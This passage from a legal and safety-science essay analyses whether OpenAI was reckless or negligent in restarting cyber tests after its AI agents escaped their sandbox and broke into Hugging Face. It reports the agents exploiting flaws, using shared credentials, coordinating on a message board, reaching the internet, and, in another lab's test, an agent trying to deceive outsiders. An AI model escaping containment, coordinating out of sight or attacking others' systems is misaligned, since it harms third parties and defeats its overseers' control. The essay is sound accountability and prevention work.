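Section 1030(a)(5)(B) is the provision that mentions recklessness, and most of its elements look easy to prove. The Act applies to "whoever" commits the offence, which includes companies. Hugging Face's servers are "protected computers", which covers practically any machine connected to the internet. The agents had no authorisation, since they used other people's credentials and exploited flaws to get in.

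Damage is a little harder to show. The Act defines it as impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and it is doubtful that copying a file impairs either. But the agents ran their own commands on production servers, and Voss notes that Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace its secret keys and bring in outside forensic specialists. If this counts as damage, the arguments about 7 July would bear on whether OpenAI caused it recklessly.

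Under (a)(5)(B), recklessness about damage matters only if somebody has first intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and that step is missing here. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. As far as the public record shows, nobody at OpenAI knew that they had until a week after the intrusion ended. Cohen and colleagues move quickly past this point. They cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had damaged a car. Porsche did not intend the damage, but it did intend to send the update.

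Civil claimants must also prove intentional access, because section 1030(g) lets victims sue only for losses caused by a violation of the Act. It also expressly bars suits for negligently designed software. An executive order of June 2026, which Cohen and colleagues also cite, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order affects how actively prosecutors pursue these cases but does not change the elements of the offence.

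### The Morris worm

The closest precedent is from November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Morris wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself onto the same machine. Computers at universities, military sites and research centres slowed down or crashed.

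In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the damage as well as to gain access. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed and upheld the conviction, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access under the version of the Act then in force. That intent was easy to prove because Morris had designed the worm to enter computers on which he had no account, partly by guessing passwords.

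Cohen and colleagues draw on the case because the worm kept spreading without further direction from Morris. The comparison is fair up to a point. Morris did not select each machine, so a prosecutor should not have to prove that someone at OpenAI selected Hugging Face. But Morris intended the worm to enter computers without their owners' consent, whereas OpenAI set its agents to attack software it had supplied for the purpose, inside an environment it meant to be closed.

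The comparison with Morris would be closer if he had been studying the worm on an isolated network in his own laboratory, found that it had already got into a machine it should not have reached, closed that route and restarted the experiment. If the worm had then escaped, he might well have been reckless about the escape. But he would not have intended it, and the Act has no offence of recklessly gaining access.

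To prove intent, a prosecutor might argue that OpenAI intended a break-in, just of a different target, as when someone shoots at one person and hits another. But the shooter's original aim was already criminal, whereas OpenAI's intended target was its own test software. The prosecutor might also argue that OpenAI was practically certain the agents would get out. The record does not support certainty, since staff had made repairs. Even certainty might not be enough, because in 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this part of the Act to avoid covering people who access someone else's files by mistake.

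The agents were trying to get into Hugging Face, so the remaining option is to attribute their purpose to the company. Voss reviews the legal commentary and finds this idea unpromising under current law. A company is liable for what its employees do at work, but models are not employees. A person who sets a dog on someone is liable for the bite, but only because that person wanted the dog to attack. Since January, a California statute, AB 316, has prevented defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. But it applies only to civil cases, and removing that defence does not establish the company's intent.

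Voss also cites the case of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by one of Uber's self-driving test cars. Investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. The Hugging Face case had no equivalent of the safety driver.

### The states' investigations and California's suit

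State governments have relied on other laws. A group of states sent a joint letter in August, and Alabama issued a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Bonta already had some leverage over the company through a binding agreement he had signed in 2025 as a condition of approving OpenAI's restructuring. It required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

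The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, an interference with rights the whole community shares.

Neither claim requires the state to prove recklessness. Liability under the Unfair Competition Law is generally strict. A statement can be "fraudulent" if it was likely to deceive the public, whatever the company believed, but to show that a practice was "unlawful", the state must prove any mental element required by the law that the practice broke. State of mind matters more at the penalty stage, because the judge must consider wilfulness when setting the amount. The law on public nuisance is less settled. In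 one line of cases, against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, California courts have required actual knowledge of the hazard. That may be one reason why the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards.

The money at stake is hard to estimate. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting a violation for every customer who read a misleading statement would make the total much larger. The state also seeks any profits OpenAI made from the practices and court orders that would change how the company tests its models.

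Several of the allegations concern what OpenAI knew. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, that it tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, and that it continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The office also alleges that OpenAI breached its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) says these include the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. This is potentially the most useful allegation for proving recklessness, because a company that has written down why it needs a safeguard will struggle to claim that it was unaware of the danger of going without it.

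The most widely reported allegation is that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua adds that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap is relevant to whether OpenAI misled the public, but the number is weak evidence of recklessness in July without dates. An incident that OpenAI discovered in September, while searching its old logs, doesn't show what anybody knew on 7 July. The state says that OpenAI has refused to provide details of the incidents, so the state may not have the dates either.

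OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said publicly that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. This is a reasonable reply on the standard of care, since a court will compare OpenAI with its competitors, but it may hurt OpenAI on the question of awareness. If the labs had identified the problem before July, OpenAI was aware of it too. If they identified it only afterwards, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its records, the statement doesn't hurt OpenAI, but it doesn't explain the restart either.

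### Foreseeable and foreseen

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint, meaning that a reasonable person would have anticipated it. That is the test for negligence. Recklessness requires that someone actually anticipated it. The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, which leaves the same question open, because only "ignored" implies that someone saw the signs. California doesn't have to choose between the two words because its claims don't depend on the difference, but a prosecutor who had to prove recklessness would.

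One reply is that OpenAI's general knowledge is enough. Four days before California sued, a group of advocacy organisations brought a separate case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that all five know there is no reliable way to control their systems. The companies' published warnings give this some support. But if such general awareness were enough, every test of a capable model at any of the five would involve conscious risk-taking, and only the justification for the risk would distinguish a careful laboratory from a reckless one.

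The better reply relies on what happened at OpenAI in the first week of July. The people who handled the server incident had just watched agents attack the infrastructure around them. A jury may infer from facts this plain that those people also foresaw a repeat. However, they made repairs before the restart, which suggests they thought they were fixing the problem. If they honestly believed the repairs were sufficient, they were at worst negligent.

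OpenAI admits that it had not yet understood the earlier warning signs when testing resumed. If someone approved the restart knowing that the company did not understand how far the agents had got, that person consciously took a risk with other people's computers. But OpenAI's statement is also consistent with everyone involved mistakenly thinking they understood, in which case nobody took that risk consciously.

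## The case that it was negligence

On this view, the people who resumed testing on 7 July honestly thought they had fixed the problem. They were careless to think so, because they had not found out how far the agents had got. But someone who carelessly believes that a danger has passed is negligent, not reckless.

OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July fits this account. Its staff closed the route that the agents had used and limited the kinds of request that agents could send to the package server. Engineers usually handle a software flaw this way, by patching it and carrying on. After the restart, the agents exploited a different flaw, which nobody at OpenAI knew about. OpenAI also reports that its network controls worked at first. On 9 July, they blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The agent got out only by exploiting the package server.

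The earlier signs had reached different teams, and those who saw one may have misread it. In Frazier, Salib and Patja's *Lawfare Daily* episode (2026), the law professor Peter Salib mentions speculation that the employee who saw an agent using the message board in May did not realise that other agents were posting too, which would have made it look minor. But Salib thinks that an agent stepping outside its sandbox would alarm anyone who was not used to it, so the lack of alarm suggests that agents were trying such things all the time. That would help explain why nobody reacted, but it would also make it harder to believe that nobody knew agents could get out.

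OpenAI might deny even negligence. It describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which a persistent model faced impossible tasks and received messages from other agents. But OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and had results showing which tasks its models had never solved, and some of its staff had seen the messages.

That the flaw was unknown is also a weak excuse. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and it relied on a piece of software to keep them in. Agents had already found a new flaw in that same server in June, so OpenAI could have foreseen that there might be another, even without knowing what it would be. The agents built the message board with a login that OpenAI had given them, so that didn't depend on a flaw. On 20 July, a day after the alert that led it to stop the tests, OpenAI cut the agents off from the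 package server and blocked their outbound network access. It could have taken those precautions on 7 July, although they would have delayed research.

### An ordinary firm that cut corners

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, also blames poor containment but distrusts OpenAI's account of it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, argues that the company presented a failure of its own controls as proof of its models' power. Its first disclosure portrayed the models as so capable and determined that they fought their way out, and OpenAI then brought the victim into a programme offering the same models for defence. Klonick thinks OpenAI used its apology to advertise its models, though she does not think it staged the incident. She calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for warnings about a technology that also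 help to sell it.

According to Klonick, OpenAI disabled its safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed another company to harm, as ordinary firms do when they cut corners. She quotes security specialists who had reached similar conclusions, including Dan Guido of the firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". She therefore doubts the value of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress unveiled the day after the disclosure. It would require large developers to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down. OpenAI could stop its agents in July but did not realise it needed to.

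If the models did something unprecedented, the escape was harder to foresee and OpenAI is less to blame, but the models' abilities matter less if the sandbox was badly built. OpenAI therefore benefits from the first, more dramatic account both as a seller of AI and as a defendant.

Klonick wrote on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, and the later evidence supports only part of her case. "Misconfigured" describes Irregular's tests for Anthropic well, since the machines were simply connected to the internet. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents there had to find and exploit new flaws. But OpenAI's shared login and unused monitors were ordinary lapses, and a model can be both very capable and badly contained.

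Cutting corners may also be more than negligence, since people who do it usually know they are doing it. If OpenAI's staff forgot to extend the monitors to these tests, that was careless, but if someone knew what the monitors were for and left them off to save effort, Klonick's phrase comes close to describing recklessness.

### How much someone has to foresee

Those who call the restart reckless and those who call it negligent often disagree about whether foreseeing the risk means foreseeing the particular route the agents took, the type of harm they did, or only that containment might fail.

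US courts do not generally require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen, so OpenAI is not necessarily cleared by the fact that nobody there foresaw the flaw that the agents exploited after the restart. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a prisoner sued officials for failing to prevent an attack by another inmate. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the criminal law's test of recklessness but added that the official need not know who would attack whom. For comparison, it cited a 1944 Massachusetts case in which a nightclub owner was guilty of manslaughter after a fire even though he could not have known who would light the match. For a laboratory, the unknown flaw is like the match. A rule that required the laboratory to foresee the flaw would excuse every escape through a new one, and a capable model is most likely to escape that way.

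Some states' criminal codes set a broader test. Under the Delaware Code's *Reckless or negligent causation*, a person who was aware of one risk can be responsible for a different result if the only difference is whose property is harmed, or if the harm is of the same kind and is not too remote or accidental. The equivalent provision in the Hawaii Revised Statutes also excludes results that depend too much on another's volition. A defence lawyer could argue that the attack on Hugging Face was such a result because the agents decided to carry it out, but would first have to persuade a court that an AI agent can count as "another".

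In July, the type of harm was unauthorised entry into someone else's computers. OpenAI's staff had just seen agents take over a server, but it was OpenAI's own. A company may take risks with its own machines, so being aware of a danger to them is not the same as being aware of a danger to other people. Someone at OpenAI was reckless about Hugging Face only if they realised that the agents might reach computers outside the company. The team that saw disallowed internet access in May had good reason to realise this. The leaders who handled the July incident had less reason, although anyone who knew that the package server was connected to the internet could have worked it out.

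Criminal recklessness depends on whether particular people actually recognized the danger. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an official must know the facts from which the danger could be inferred and must also draw the inference. The Restatement's definition of recklessness in tort law doesn't require the inference. On the type-of-harm test, then, OpenAI was probably negligent and arguably reckless in tort.

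The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, applied *Farmer* and held that defendants must actually have known that their own conduct put the plaintiff at substantial risk. Under that standard, it isn't enough that OpenAI could foresee that containment might fail, as anyone who builds a sandbox can. The conduct here was OpenAI's restart with the repairs already in place, so the repairs are the best evidence for the negligence view.

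The type-of-harm test fits the law best. It leaves a fairly narrow question of fact, which is whether anyone who approved the restart realised that the agents could get from the server to other people's computers and doubted that the repairs would stop them.

### Judging the restart after the event

Anyone who judges the restart today knows that the agents were back on the internet within a day. That makes it hard to judge fairly how the risk looked on 7 July. Once people know an outcome, they overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

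Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff didn't tell some students the result, and told each of the others that one of the four outcomes had happened, often falsely. Among English-speaking students, those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome had happened rated it more likely than those who were not told the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

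Asking people to ignore the outcome made little difference. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they had not heard it, the gap was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when they had to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. The second task resembles a juror's, because a juror must work out how things looked to somebody else.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence about the war said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed that the British had won thought this more relevant than students who were given no outcome. For the same reason, the message board from May might look more important to investigators now.

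FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the experiments, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful one had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, reported by Seda and colleagues in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), had 431 participants in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The bias has appeared in many other settings, but its size in this kind of task is uncertain.

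Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested negligence judgments more directly in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They gave 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. Ice or debris caught under the bridge could cause a flood, which would do $1 million of damage. The city could prevent this by paying an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter. By Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

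One group acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24%) would have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held the city responsible for not doing so. Committee members and jurors heard practically the same evidence, including testimony that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years (about 8%) and had never risen as high as the new bridge.

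The experiment was small. The jurors were students who decided alone, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had to prove the case. A real jury might do better, but the gap is large enough to worry about. If people judge the restart the same way, many who now call it negligent would have approved it on 7 July.

### What corrects hindsight

Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to help. Kamin and Rachlinski gave about half of their jurors a judge's warning about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. Of these jurors, 56% held the city responsible, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review in a psychology journal, also finds that warnings have no discernible effect, but suggests that helping people reconstruct how things looked before the outcome was known might work.

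The methods that have reduced the bias make people do more than imagine. In some experiments, participants had to write down reasons another outcome might have occurred. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that courts could add this step to a verdict form. Courts could also split a trial so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the accident, although jurors would probably guess that one had happened. An investigator of the Hugging Face incident could give outside engineers a disguised account of the server takeover and the repairs, ending on 6 July, and ask whether they would resume testing.

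A written warning is less exposed to hindsight than an opinion about what was obvious, because its date, wording and recipients don't change. But hindsight can still affect how important the warning seems. In the drawbridge experiment, both the committee members and the jurors saw a memo from the city's disaster commission that described the danger of flooding and recommended considering an operator. The memo proved that the city knew about the danger, but three-quarters of the committee members still thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Similarly, the monitoring alert of 27 June shows that OpenAI had information about the scanning, but not that letting the run continue was unreasonable.

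Hindsight can affect findings of recklessness too. Under *Farmer*, jurors may infer that an official knew of a risk because it was obvious, and more risks look obvious after an accident. The Court also lets jurors infer knowledge if the risk was well documented or officials had noted it before, and if this particular official had probably seen the information. This second inference is less vulnerable to hindsight.

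Investigators should still give the outcome some weight. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for not systematically considering what an outcome can reveal about the earlier risk. Suppose an investigator thinks the chance of another escape within a week was equally likely to have been 2% or 40%. An escape is 20 times as likely at the higher figure, so after one has happened the investigator should be about 95% confident in 40%. The escape is therefore good evidence that the restart was dangerous, which matters for negligence, but very weak evidence about whether anyone at OpenAI knew.

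### What other laboratories were doing

OpenAI can also point out that its competitors had similar failures. Courts treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Learned Hand decided 15 years before the *Anna C* case. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With working radios, the tugs' masters would have heard the evening forecast of stronger winds and could have sheltered on the way.

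The tugs' owner argued that tugs did not generally carry company radios. Hand noted, in a passage that Whitney, an economist at Occidental College, reproduces for students, that only one line supplied them. On other lines, crews brought their own, and the private sets on these tugs were out of order. But radios were cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand held that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that a company is at fault for omitting them even if every other company does too.

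The monitors closely parallel the radios, since OpenAI already had them but did not use them in these tests. Even if no other laboratory had monitored such tests, that alone would not show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

The similar failures are also weaker evidence of common practice than their number suggests. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests that Irregular ran, so they do not show that three developers independently considered this level of containment adequate. And nobody has reported that any of these companies found agents in control of one of its servers and resumed testing two days later.

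Hand had better evidence about the tugs, because four other tows in the area had gone into shelter after receiving the morning forecast, which was milder than the evening one. He remarked that courts rarely see what impartial experts did in the same circumstances. The nearest equivalent here is Anthropic's decision to halt its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day before it identified any incident of its own. But Anthropic acted after OpenAI's disclosure, so it knew something OpenAI had not known on 7 July. The UK's AI Security Institute could also have known about the disclosure, yet it began a test with open internet access two days after Anthropic stopped.

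Common practice probably helps OpenAI more against a charge of recklessness than against one of negligence. Conduct is harder to call a gross deviation, as the Model Penal Code requires, if most of the industry behaves the same way. But this defence applies to the weak monitoring and shared servers, which may have been common, and not to the restart.

### What a laboratory can still call unforeseen

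Since OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, no developer that follows the news can plausibly claim it never imagined a model could leave a test and break into another company. The failures in Irregular's tests showed that this could happen without a sophisticated escape, and in the UK institute's test, an agent tried to deceive people outside the test.

A previously unknown software flaw is also a weaker excuse than it used to be. In its August report, OpenAI advised other organisations to assume that models may find unknown flaws and attack the controls, and never to treat a single control as fully reliable. If OpenAI loses another model through an unknown flaw in its only barrier, it will have ignored its own advice. A competitor whose security staff had read the report would be in much the same position. A small developer that had never heard of the report might be unaware of the danger, but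 a court would probably find that it should have known.

Some failures could still be unforeseen. A safeguard might fail soon after competent outsiders tested it, or a model might cause an unprecedented kind of harm. In either case, the developer could have taken every reasonable precaution and so not be negligent.

OpenAI could not claim that its incident of 20 September was unforeseeable, because its safety case had addressed that type of failure. Its best defence is that it reasonably thought the failure unlikely. That defence depends on how carefully it had checked, and testing which network services the sandbox could reach should have revealed the one the model used.

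## How safety science classifies errors and rule-breaking

Courts decide who should pay or be punished, while accident investigators in aviation, medicine and heavy industry mostly want to prevent the next accident. Investigators have developed their own categories for what people did and why, which separate whether someone broke a rule deliberately from whether they realised that harm might follow. Somebody at OpenAI, for example, may have knowingly departed from safe practice without believing that it would cause harm.

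Much of the vocabulary comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) starts from what the person intended. In a slip or a lapse, the action goes wrong, while in a mistake the action goes as planned but the plan is bad. An engineer who means to disconnect a test machine from the internet but disconnects the one next to it has made a slip. One who forgets to switch the monitors back on after maintenance has had a lapse. A team that leaves the monitors off because it believes no model could get past the sandbox has made a mistake. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, a study of accidents in South Korea, uses a similar scheme from Britain's Health and Safety Executive and notes that experienced, well-trained people make such errors too.

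### Four kinds of violation

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe practice, usually with no wish to cause harm. Reason became interested in violations after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, in which operators shut down one safety system after another to finish a test. His *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008) describes four kinds of violation.

A routine violation is a habitual shortcut. Reason compares it to the muddy tracks people wear across a park because the planned path takes longer. At an AI laboratory, researchers might share one login because getting a separate one for each test takes a day. Such habits spread where following the rule is a nuisance and nobody gets into trouble for ignoring it.

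Optimising violations serve a personal aim, such as excitement or showing off. Some ships' officers, for example, steer close to another vessel to display their skill. A researcher would commit a similar violation by lifting a network restriction, outside the approved test plan, just to see how far a model would get.

In a situational violation, people cannot do the job within the rules. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. But some couplings were so short that they only reached when the wagons were pressed against each other, so shunters stood there anyway, and some died every year. An AI lab creates the same kind of situation if it bans all outside connections and then assigns a test that needs software from the internet.

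Exceptional violations happen in unfamiliar or extreme circumstances. Reason describes a pipeline inspector who jumps into a pit after a colleague overcome by poisonous gas, although he has learned to radio for help instead. The equivalent at an AI lab might be an engineer who gives an agent an administrator's password during an outage to restore the system.

Threats do little to prevent most of this rule-breaking, if a study Reason reports is typical. Among 182 operators on a North Sea platform, four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking. They included how highly the operators rated their own skill and how well the work had been planned. A model based on supervision and punishment accounted for only 20%, and adding it to the four factors raised the total to just 67%. A laboratory that responds to an escape with stricter rules and penalties but keeps the same deadlines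 and awkward tools should expect more shortcuts.

### Reason's decision tree

Reason also drew up a decision tree for judging how much blame an act deserves. An investigator takes each act separately and works through these questions:

1. **Did the person intend both the action and its consequences?** If so, the act is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. **Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs?** This is highly culpable, though less so if the person was treating a medical condition.
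3. **Was the person knowingly violating safe operating procedures?** If so, the investigator checks whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they were, the act is a "possible reckless violation". If they were not, it is a system-induced violation, and the problem lies more with the system than with the person.
4. **If there was no knowing violation, would a comparable person have done the same?** This is the substitution test. If the answer is yes, the error is blameless, although someone with a history of unsafe acts may need training or counselling.
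5. **If a comparable person would have done better, does poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain the difference?** If so, it is a system-induced error. If not, it is a "possible negligent error".

Reason took the substitution test from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of similar qualifications and experience, who sees events as they appeared at the time. If the replacement would probably have done the same, blaming the individual only obscures the faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking colleagues whether they could be sure they wouldn't have done the same. Colleagues who know about the accident will find that hard to answer fairly, for the same reason that jurors do.

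One technician's bad wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. The technician fails the substitution test, because a properly trained colleague would have done better. But he had largely taught himself the job and had little supervision, so Reason classes the error as system-induced. Reason thinks, from experience rather than a count, that 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

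Regulators still use versions of the tree, including Traficom's *Decision making chart* in Finland. The tree has a serious gap for AI laboratories, because an investigator can find someone reckless only if they broke a procedure. Staff are therefore likely to be judged more leniently at a laboratory with fewer rules. Suppose a laboratory had no rule about restarting tests after a breach, and a manager who fully understood the danger restarted them anyway. Under the tree, this would be, at worst, a possible negligent error, but under the Model Penal Code the manager could be reckless.

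### Error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who began in aviation, built a different scheme around risk. His *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) describes a hospital worker who drew a patient's blood early one morning. She knew the rules required her to label the tubes at the bedside, but the bright lights were annoying the patient, so she switched them off and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station. There she accidentally picked up someone else's tube and put her patient's name on it. The patient later had a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion. Marx classes the worker as negligent rather than reckless because, although she broke the rule on purpose, she saw no significant risk in doing so.

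Marx contrasts her with a technologist who needed a second person to check a unit of blood. The only person available was a supervisor she disliked, so she forged a colleague's initials instead. The blood was correct and nobody was harmed, but Marx considers this reckless because one could probably show that she knew the risk of skipping the check.

In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx reduces the scheme to three classes. Human error is inadvertent, and managers should respond by consoling the person and looking for faults in the system. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that people have convinced themselves is acceptable, such as skipping a second identity check because the nurse already knows the patient. Managers should respond by coaching the person and changing whatever made the shortcut attractive. Reckless behaviour is choosing to put others in harm's way,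 as a drunk driver does, and it is the only class Marx would punish. A policy of responding in these three ways is known as a just culture.

The response should be the same whether or not anyone was hurt. Marx criticises a Texas hospital that gave nurses 5 penalty points for a medication error if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. Nurses could lose their jobs for having more than 55 points, so a nurse could be dismissed for one honest error that killed a patient, while a nurse who made an error while intoxicated could stay if the patient was unharmed. By Marx's reasoning, OpenAI's restart on 7 July was as blameworthy as it would have been if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

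Marx's later work is closer to criminal law. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) describes a 2019 version that adds two classes, knowledge and purpose, to the original three.

### How organisations drift towards danger

An organisation can also become dangerous gradually, without anyone choosing to take a large risk. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gives the standard model in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures work as happening in a space with three boundaries. An organisation runs out of money if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and loses control and may have an accident if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff save effort to stay away from the second. Both pressures move the work towards the third. A safety campaign counteracts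 them only while it lasts.

Rasmussen applies the model to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. People in different departments had made separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could see how the decisions fitted together. Reason adds that management had refused to pay for bridge lights showing whether the doors were open. The company later fitted them to its other ferries for a few hundred pounds each.

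Backup safeguards can hide this drift, because neglecting one has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose a model would get past a sandbox's first barrier in 2% of runs, and a second barrier stops nine out of ten of those attempts, leaving a 0.2% risk of escape per run. If the team stops maintaining the second barrier and it fails, the risk rises tenfold. But the chance of completing 30 runs without an escape falls only from about 94% to 55%. The team will probably have a clean record either way, and may conclude that it never needed the second barrier.

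### The *Challenger* launch

The best-known study of drift concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. After studying NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the natural suspicion that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) quotes her conclusion that there was "no intentional managerial wrongdoing, no rule violations, no conspiracy".

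According to the magazine *Astronomy*, worries about the O-rings began in the late 1970s. Engineers fixed each problem as they found it, and then new ones appeared. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions one fix, a heat-resistant putty used as an extra sealant. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. At each review, staff compared the latest damage with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original standard, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it.

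Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Repeated departures from a standard come to seem acceptable because nothing bad has yet followed. She told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, adds another cause: separate groups within NASA each held part of the knowledge and tended to keep it to themselves.

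Before the launch, some engineers still warned about the cold weather, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. This complicates Vaughan's account, because the managers who overruled the warning had been told there might be a danger. But their decision is also what one would expect after years of normalisation, when anyone who wants to stop a launch has to prove that flying is unsafe.

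### Why drift is hard for courts

NASA's managers knew about the O-ring damage, discussed it, and formally accepted it. To a prosecutor, this looks like knowingly accepting a risk. But if Vaughan is right, the managers sincerely believed that the fixes and the successful flights had shown the danger was small. They had all the facts but no longer drew the conclusion an outsider would. Under the Model Penal Code, that state of mind is closer to negligence than to recklessness.

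People who knew the facts but didn't recognize the danger might still be reckless under the Restatement's tort test if those facts would have made the danger obvious to another person in their position. The result depends on who that other person is, because a new engineer might be horrified by damage that a colleague with years of successful launches would consider normal.

Wilful blindness does not fit either, because NASA's staff kept looking at the evidence. A prosecutor would also find it difficult to say when anyone became guilty. If each launch was only slightly riskier than the one before, the prosecutor must explain why a particular launch was a gross deviation when the previous one was not.

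Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, argues that the law relies too heavily on deterrence, which assumes that people weigh the costs and benefits of wrongdoing and that a large enough penalty will change their minds. Vaughan objects that this ignores how an organisation's structure and history shape what its members prefer. People who think they are doing their jobs properly do not think the threat applies to them. The Model Penal Code's drafters, in a passage Marx quotes, argued that people who know they can be punished for inadvertent harm have an extra reason to think before they act. That argument is persuasive for a single careless decision, but less so for drift, because NASA's staff did think before each launch.

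### Matching the safety classes to the law

The table below compares the safety classes with the legal levels of fault. The match is worst for routine violations and normalised deviance.

| Safety class | Nearest legal level | Match | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | None, or ordinary negligence | Partial | A just culture consoles the person, but the victim may still be owed compensation. |
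| Mistake | None, or ordinary negligence | Partial | A mistake that most peers would make can still be negligent if the whole industry is careless. |
| Routine violation | Ordinary or gross negligence | **Poor** | The breach is deliberate, but the person may see no danger of harm. |
| Optimising violation | Negligence or recklessness | Partial | The level depends on awareness of the danger. Thrills and showing off will not justify the risk. |
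| Situational violation | Often none for the worker | Partial | The fault may lie with whoever imposed an unworkable rule. |
| Exceptional violation | Any level up to recklessness | Partial | An emergency may justify a risk that would otherwise be reckless. |
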